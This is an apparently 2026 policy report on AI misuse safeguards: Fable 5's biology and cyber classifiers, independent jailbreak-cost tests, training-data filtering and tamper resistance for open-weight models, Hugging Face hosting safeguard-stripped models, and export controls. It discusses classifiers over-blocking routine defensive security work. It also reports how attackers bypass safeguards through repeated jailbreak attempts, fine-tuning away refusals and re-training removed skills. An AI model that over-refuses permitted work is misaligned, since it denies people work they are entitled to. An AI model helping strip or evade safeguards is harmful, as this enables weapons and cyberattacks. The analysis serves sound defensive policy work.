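Anthropic's next major change to Fable 5 loosened its safeguard on biology questions. The company had launched the model with almost all such questions blocked, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and useful biology can look very similar. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months.

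Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the replacement, which the company announced on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, hand-overs of biology questions to the weaker Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

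Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. The 85% fall in false alarms is an improvement only if the classifier doesn't also miss many more harmful requests. Anthropic has since started a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

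Anthropic has also extended the system to more models. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same kinds of classifier as Fable 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do too, and that both may redirect riskier cyber requests to Opus 4.8. This older, less advanced model is now the standard fallback for cyber requests across much of the company's range.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic is also delaying its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Delaying a model is safer than fixing its safeguards after launch, when people are already trying to break them, but it is expensive and competitors don't have to wait.

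### How the safeguards compare with OpenAI's and Google's

Independent tests suggest that the strength of safeguards varies a great deal between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading hosted models. In July, FAR.AI broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

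This test is better evidence for Fable 5's safeguards than Anthropic's 99% figure, because outsiders ran it and didn't limit it to one known technique. A better-funded or luckier attacker might still find a bypass. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that includes only defences other developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impractical.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models from OpenAI and Google. In its tests, a single attempt to bypass safeguards had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance with Gemini 4 Neon was similar, at 6.2%. These tests differ too much from FAR.AI's to show whether Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

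As on the cyber ranges, repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones. But the calculation shows why a host also needs monitoring, so that it can close an account before its fiftieth obvious attack.

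### The burden on defenders

Even before Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filters, security professionals complained that the filters blocked a lot of routine defensive work. Johnson reported the complaint in early July and expected the new classifier to make such work harder still. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security had warned in June of the same problem for defenders.

Anthropic still tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. Its billing rules also suggest that cyber false alarms remain relatively common. To discourage organised attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, which do not include cybersecurity.

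Anthropic's main reply is that the filters made it possible to release the model. Most users never ask about hacking, and they get nearly all of Fable 5's abilities. When the classifier works as intended, defenders can still use Fable 5 for debugging, patching and responding to attacks. Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable 5 doesn't, and defenders whom Opus also blocks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The company is also using signs of an account's trustworthiness to reduce false alarms on its Opus models.

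These replies work well for the general public but less well for professional defenders. The verification programme covers Opus, so a penetration tester who proves a legitimate purpose still doesn't get Fable 5's full abilities. Mythos 5 would be the better tool, but only selected organisations have access. Small security firms are the most likely to be left out, and they often protect the hospitals and local businesses that can't afford a large security team.

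The case for blocking defenders' requests also gets weaker as open-weight models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in UK AISI's tests, so criminals can use it without a filter, while defenders' blocked requests to Fable 5 still go to an older model. Some defenders will reasonably switch to Kimi too. Strict filters make most sense for abilities that only the newest hosted models have, and Anthropic's rule on finding flaws implies that it should relax its filters as other models gain the same abilities.

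Public measurement might push developers in that direction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so a developer can't get a high score just by blocking more requests. But the index can't show whether a particular penetration tester has permission to attack a system. To establish that, Anthropic would have to verify many more defenders and accept the risk that some will misuse their access or lose control of their accounts.

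## Protections for open-weight models and the sites that host them

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards after release, but an open-weight model's protections must be built into the weights before publication and keep working when people alter those weights. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist alteration, or let outsiders test a hosted version before publishing the weights. After publication, only the sites that distribute the model can restrict access, and only to the copies they store.

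### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, but if the model never learned that knowledge, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have found it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

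O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. They then retrained the models on such text, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times better than existing methods applied after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

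Casper and colleagues estimate that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. However, it threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

The biology study also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore does more to stop a novice who relies on what the model learned in training than to stop someone who already has the right papers.

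It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the models in the study. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and they might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may not discover such a failure until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start the training again.

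Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's filtering of biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data as a case where filtering was ineffective. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Across the studies they review, filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on narrow scientific topics and simple habits such as refusing harmful requests. This is plausible because a model can learn a habit from a few examples but needs many more to learn a field.

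The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release." Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the agenda and also helped write the review and the biology study, so the three endorsements are not independent.

### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

A developer can remove a lot of virology from a model's training data and still have an excellent programming assistant. Hacking is much harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code closely, understand how the program uses memory, run it, interpret the crash and try again, as programmers do when they fix a bug. A model trained without any text about attacks might still learn a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming.

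Hacking is also more of a skill than a body of facts, and models learn skills partly by practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so filtering documents out of the training data doesn't remove what it learns this way. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive work.

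### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to AsiaOne, the company said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier says nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

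Moonshot then measured the effect on a test it has not published. The model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the core of Linux. The program's usual defences are on. To solve the task, the model has to make the program run code of the model's choosing, and it has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models:

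| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the roughly 57 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. The model Moonshot released still exploited four out of five flaws.

Even the 9.5-point effect of the filtering is uncertain. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. Moonshot may have used more tasks, but if there were only 21, the effect is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance.

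The scoring could also understate a real loss, because a model that fails once gets two more tries. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would imply that the success rate per attempt fell from about 54% to about 43%. But an attacker with a private copy of a program can try far more than three times, so the drop in their chance of eventually succeeding would be even smaller.

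The result also provides little evidence about filtering from the start of training, as was done in the biology study, because K3.1 Pro began as K3 and the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. The large gain that remained may have come from general programming practice, or the filter may have missed a lot of security material. Moonshot's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

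The release met Moonshot's own standard, since the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. The filtered model also scored just below DeepSeek's, while the unfiltered one would have scored just above it. But under this standard, as under OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models, the general level of capability could keep rising with each release. The standard also doesn't account for the difference between a hosted model behind classifiers and one that anyone can run without them.

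Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison at all. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could be asked for the same comparison, and that would be a small request.

### Whether further training would restore the ability

Nobody has published a test of whether retraining K3.1 Pro brings back what the filtering removed, but there is good reason to expect that it would. The model kept its general coding skill, and someone could use security exercises and disclosed flaws, which are easy to find, to give it much the same practice that Moonshot took out.

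The main obstacle is probably the model's size, which makes retraining expensive. Extra security training on gpt-oss had poor results, but these are weak evidence of how well it would work on K3.1 Pro, which is far better at long tasks.

Retraining the released model on security tasks would show how much training it needs to reach 90.5%. Moonshot could run this experiment most easily because it has both versions. The result may not matter much for K3.1 Pro, since an attacker who starts at 81% has little left to recover on this test. It would matter a great deal for a future model whose filtering had worked better.

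The main independent evidence is UK AISI's December test, in which K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, but the test does not verify Moonshot's figures. Faisal notes that it covered network attacks but not exploit writing, and UK AISI had only the filtered version of the model, so it could not measure what the filtering had removed.

The test does show how much ability was left. On one range, K3.1 Pro started outside the network with no login details and only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack, and it completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

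### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Unlearning trains the model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Another method is tamper-resistant training. In one common form, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that it makes little progress.

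Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that these methods are usually criticised for either weakening useful abilities or failing when someone tries to get round them. They think it is far too early to give up on the methods, and that developers who publish weights should spend much more on improving them. So far, though, filtering has done better, clearly outperforming later-stage methods of this kind in the biology study.

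The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to guess how people will attack. It publishes the weights once, and attackers can then examine them and try different data, longer training or another method. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining require a lot of data and computing power.

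How expensive it must be to restore a dangerous ability to a protected model depends on what other models are available. A cost of $100,000 would deter many people if they had no alternative, but almost nobody if they could download an equally capable unprotected model for free. A single careful developer therefore can't achieve much while its competitors publish similar models without protective training.

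It would help if developers reported which methods their protections had withstood, with how much training and at what cost. They should test harmless retraining as well as attacks, since FAR.AI found that retraining a model on safe answers could accidentally weaken its refusals.

### Offering a hosted version before the weights

Moonshot released both of its recent models as hosted services first and promised the weights for a later date. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release of this kind, because a developer that still controls access can watch how people use the model and change its plans. Moonshot left itself less than two weeks each time:

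| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted version | 16 July | 23 October |
| Weights promised by | 27 July | 4 November |
| First UK AISI results published | 23 July | 8 December |

The delay was useful for K3 because it would have given Moonshot a few days to reconsider if the assessment had been alarming. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment four days before the weights were due, and they found K3 well behind the leading American models. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports.

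The public got no such warning about K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, more than a month before UK AISI published its results. UK AISI may have had those results earlier and told Moonshot privately, but outsiders who wanted to argue against publishing the weights could rely only on Moonshot's own figures.

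Longer delays would be better for testing. But however long the delay, testers who can only send requests to a hosted version can't retrain the model, so they can't find out how dangerous someone else could make it. The developer has to give them access to the weights or do the retraining itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A delay for testing also does nothing unless somebody is prepared to act on the results. Özcan and colleagues complain that the developer alone decides whether to publish. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and perhaps some weights available only to verified users. Restricting access this way might work for a small group of laboratories, but with thousands of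 verified users, one leak would make the weights public.

### Hugging Face's rules and what it hosts

Most people who download open-weight models get them from hosting sites, and Hugging Face is the best known. Its content policy forbids models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Some are likely to be small, old or damaged, and the same original can appear many times, so the total is not a count of dangerous models. It may also leave out stripped models with other tags or none.

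Stokel-Walker reported in November that in early October Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. According to the report, the same uploader still had other models on the site without their safeguards, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader advertised that a model had succeeded in tests at producing ransomware. If that description is accurate, it is difficult to see how the model complies with the policy.

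The policy seems to depend heavily on what a model is for. That makes sense for a program written to steal passwords, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which can help with an attack whatever its description says. The uploader of the removed model had openly stated an offensive purpose. The site might have allowed the same weights with a blander description.

Moderation has also been weak for other kinds of model. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which may soon give the site more money for moderation. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want many of these models in circulation, because it sells the chips that run them.

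### Whether takedowns are worth it

The argument against takedowns is that they come too late. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face, and hundreds of versions stripped of their safeguards have appeared since its release. Removing one of those leaves the others, and anyone with the original can make another. Uploaders might also move to sites with no rules, where researchers would find their activity harder to monitor.

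Some people want these models for good reasons. The developer of a tool that removes safeguards told reporters that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. That developer is not neutral, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, also says the models help professionals who investigate flaws, even though he thinks giving them away is clearly risky. Defenders might well want such a model when Fable 5 blocks their requests.

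Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments, could contribute to a major attack.

A takedown can be useful even if some copies survive, because it stops a site from listing a dangerous model in its search results, storing it for free and delivering it quickly to anyone who asks. This is the barrier to casual misuse that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, and it is probably higher for the biggest models. A copy of Kimi K3 compressed to half a byte per parameter would still take up 1.4 terabytes. A file that size is awkward to share without a large host, which might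 stop casual users but would not stop a well-funded group.

This is a good reason to act quickly against the most capable stripped models, but a weak reason to try to remove all 6,500. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 illustrate the risk from the capable ones. 何 reports that the model built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. A small model that can barely write a program is a much lower priority, however it is tagged.

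Sites could also restrict the riskiest models without deleting them, by requiring users to identify themselves before downloading or by keeping the models out of search results. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants ways to customise models that don't remove every safeguard. Tools that trace a modified model to its original would help sites find renamed copies, though Casper and colleagues list such tracing among the problems that still need research.

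None of these measures would have made much difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of UK AISI's attack tasks even with its safeguards in place. A copy stripped of its safeguards adds little to the original for such tasks, so a site that deleted every stripped copy but kept the original would have removed almost none of the danger.

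## Government measures for models whose weights are public

The US government got Fable 5 taken offline with one letter to one company. A similar order about Kimi K3.1 Pro would achieve very little, even if Moonshot AI were an American company, because Moonshot can't switch off the copies that other people hold. To limit what people do with an open-weight model, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, or control something people still need afterwards, such as chips or online services.

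### How US export law treats published weights

US export rules generally do not cover "published" technology or software, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. That is slightly too broad, because some licences carry conditions, and a limit on sharing the weights might take a model outside the definition. But most of the leading Chinese models come with very few conditions.

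A developer could need an export licence to send unpublished weights to one customer in Shanghai, but not to post the same weights online for everyone, because publishing them takes them outside the export rules.

The US government has so far chosen not to restrict models whose weights are public. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict them yet. The advice came a week after Meta published its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and two years before UK AISI and CAISI reported that an open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

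The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights only for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the rule excluded open-weight models. An essay in Just Security connects this exclusion with the backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models. The Commerce Department's decisions not to enforce the rule, and then to rescind it in November 2026, therefore did not affect open-weight models.

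Controlling a private sale of model weights but not their public release may seem odd. The usual defence is that publication benefits the public in ways a private sale does not. This defence was more convincing when open-weight models were further behind hosted ones.

### Control before publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The earliest is between the end of training and publication, when only the developer has copies of the weights. A government could require worst-case testing, a waiting period or a licence at this stage. It can prevent a release completely only at this stage.

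The United States has no public process for doing this. Developers can't correct open-weight models after release, yet the country's voluntary review framework reportedly excludes them, so they get less government review than closed models.

The Commerce Department could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights with the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic, since the weights would still be unpublished when the letter arrived. But the department would probably have to show that posting weights online is an export it has the power to license. A clearer solution would be to change the definition of "published" in the export regulations. They already make an exception for some published encryption software, which stays under export control.

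Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free-speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

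That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. People mostly want weights for what they do when a computer runs them, though researchers also publish them so that others can study them. Even if a court decided that weights were speech, the government could still regulate what they do, but it would need a good reason and a reasonably narrow rule.

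American courts generally expect a government that licenses speech in advance to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Vagle's advice seems sensible whichever way the courts decide, because adding these protections would take little effort compared with the harm of losing the whole system in court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

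A bigger limitation is that an American licence would not bind a Chinese developer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese government is best placed to act before those models are published.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's text, 商务部 (2026), covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power.

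Two of the draft's AI entries directly concern cyber-offence. One would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The government proposed these controls because it fears that criminals or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, according to state television's interview with a ministry spokesperson (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

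The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the main thresholds for models and agents:

| Technology | What would bring it under control | Draft treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of a large model | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or abilities ranked in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Model offered as a service | Training on China's "important data" | Restricted |
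| Model offered as a service | Training on "core data", a more sensitive legal category | Banned |
| Agent technology | Any one of several measures, such as reliably planning 20 or more subtasks, coordinating 60 or more agents, or using 200 or more outside tools | Restricted |
| High-performance agent | Built only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |

The computing threshold is the same as in the rescinded American rule. The parameter threshold is easier to enforce, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters, while only the developer's records show how much computing was used. The ranking covers very capable models that fall below the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 荣 puts it in the top ten. Under a top-ten rule, a model's legal status could change whenever a competitor releases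 something better.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. According to 荣, the draft would have little practical effect on the already open versions of Kimi and Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not get the same exemption.

The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches users abroad. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the spokesperson's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua:

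| Route to foreign users | Draft treatment |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
| A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad, where the risk is fairly easy to control | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Needs an export licence |
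| A new open-source release | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes past open releases from future ones. The spokesperson said the automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they had reported the release.

The draft therefore has much the same gap as the American rule. A Chinese developer would need a full licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but could get near-automatic permission to publish the model. The bank could then install the published model itself.

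This makes more sense if the main aim is to stop foreign companies from acquiring valuable technology. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Publishing a model, unlike selling a company, doesn't give a single buyer control of the technology.

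The cyber entries have more to do with misuse, but it is unclear whether they would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. If officials treated such a model as banned malicious-code technology, its developer presumably couldn't use the automatic licence, and Chinese developers might have to stop publishing their best models. The promise of easy licences for open releases suggests that officials mean the entries to cover specialised attack tools. Under that reading, the model that matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's ranges could still be exported.

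### The registration duty already in force

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, this applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Exporters must name the recipient and destination, and state the technology's purpose and expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

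Open release seems to be included in practice. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The report, which relies on a social media account linked to state television, calls the registration an approval, but the ministry's announcement describes only a duty to supply information and does not mention a safety test.

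Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the registration duty began. Like K3, the model is presumably well above the size threshold, so the duty evidently did not prevent its release.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December, which would mean the registration duty still applies.

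In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned in August against assuming that Beijing had settled on openness. Xi Jinping had called in July for both open-source development and secure, controllable AI, and Webster argued that the government had not decided how to balance them. The October draft also leaves this balance undecided, because it makes open release easy for now but would give officials advance notice of each release and a licensing process they could tighten later.

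### Computing power

The United States can't license Chinese weights, but it can try to make the next Chinese model harder to train, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did with the interim rule it issued in November. American rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) says the interim rule should prevent this.

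The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that serve such companies, even if only the customer's ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

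Data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, is exempt, but somebody has to check that the customer is not training a language model on the same chips.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they file reports. Other countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

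Computing power is a promising place for control because training takes so much of it. Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁶ operations, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The work would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips, the developer would need a little over three months. A data centre would find it hard not to notice a customer of that size.

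Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 is about 1.4 terabytes, so 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. The rule applies to large volumes of computing, so it probably won't stop a criminal group from renting a few machines to run a model it has downloaded. It also can't affect models already public.

The effect could be modest even for future models. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability by training an existing base model further, which normally takes much less computing than training a new one from scratch. In January, BIS had also made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review.

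Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published before the November rule, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because developers find ways to train with less computing, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies that police it. This is a good reason not to depend on chip controls alone, but a control can be worth having even if it only delays the next model, because defenders can use the extra time. If the rule works, open-weight models should lag further behind hosted ones, but it is too new for anyone to measure that.

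### Hosts, online services and Chinese models

Governments can also regulate the companies that distribute open-weight models or run them for others. Chatham House suggests formal controls on access when people use a model, as one of several layers. A law could require cloud companies to put classifiers and monitoring around the most capable open-weight models, whichever country the models came from. Most people can't run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, so such a law would restore some of the protections lost when a developer publishes weights.

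A law requiring computing services to monitor their users would work best against casual misuse. A well-funded attacker could buy hardware or use a service in a country without such a law. Legitimate users would also have to accept monitoring, which some chose open weights to avoid.

The White House has accused Moonshot of distillation. If true, that might justify a penalty, but it has little to do with how dangerous Kimi K3 is. A model trained without distillation could be just as useful to an attacker.

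Penalizing the developer also doesn't restrict access to the weights. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts American exports to the company. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions could go further by deterring American websites and cloud companies from carrying a developer's models, but the developer could argue that the sanctions statute protects published weights as "informational materials".

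The summary of the November rule lists restrictions on chips and data centres, but none on Americans who download Chinese weights.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. Large companies would probably obey a ban on using particular models, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. To enforce it against individuals, officials would have to find out what people keep on their own computers. A ban would therefore take the models away from banks and hospitals much more reliably than from criminals.

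### European and British measures

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It relaxes some documentation duties for free and open-source models, but not for models with "systemic risk". That category includes by default any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

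The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, such an order would resemble what Commerce did in June, but with a clearer legal basis. For an open-weight model, the developer could only remove its own download page and stop offering updates, so the duties to test and reduce risks before release are likely to be more useful.

In Britain, AISI has tested the main Chinese models and the NCSC has told organisations how to prepare for them. These measures give defenders some warning but do not restrict the weights. For K3.1 Pro, the public warning came only after the weights were released.

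### Whether governments should restrict open weights

The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas delaying a harmless one for three months only deprives people of its benefits for that time. This is a strong argument for testing and short delays, but a weaker one for permanent bans, because people lose more of a harmless model's benefits the longer it is withheld.

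The argument also depends on which open-weight models are already available. Suppose an American developer wants to publish a model that is five months ahead of every other open-weight model. Blocking it could give defenders up to five months to prepare. If the model is only as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, blocking it would give them almost no extra time, because attackers can already download Kimi. A rule that applied only to models much more capable than existing open-weight models would avoid most of the pointless restrictions, but developers could still release slightly more capable models one after another.

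Opponents of restriction worry most that users will move to foreign models. An essay in Lawfare describes how Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the order against Fable 5. The release shows that a government outside China is willing to build on Chinese weights, and a ban on American open-weight models would leave such governments with fewer alternatives. The timing is little evidence that the order itself drove the city to a Chinese model, because work on the model must have started well before the order.

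*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) presents free Chinese weights as a way to create dependence, with companies giving away the model and selling the products and services around it, much as Huawei built up its position in telecoms. The comparison is only partly right, because a supplier can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. But the customer may still depend on the supplier for the next version, which under China's draft would need a licence from Beijing, though perhaps a nearly automatic one.

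Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That could reduce dependence on China and give companies a better default model. It would do little to prevent deliberate misuse unless the American models were also harder to alter, because attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest protections.

Just Security has also published an argument that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. This is a reasonable objection to controls meant to preserve American leadership, but a weaker one to controls meant to protect hospitals and power companies, for which a few extra months could matter a great deal. The earlier Just Security essay calls partial limits on open models porous and suggests that developers choose how to release each model according to its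 risks. That would be more precise than a ban by country, but someone other than the developer would have to check the risk assessment.

Restrictions would also affect defenders, who may turn to open-weight models when hosted models block their work. A government that delayed public release could reduce this effect by giving vetted defenders the weights early, though the weights might leak.

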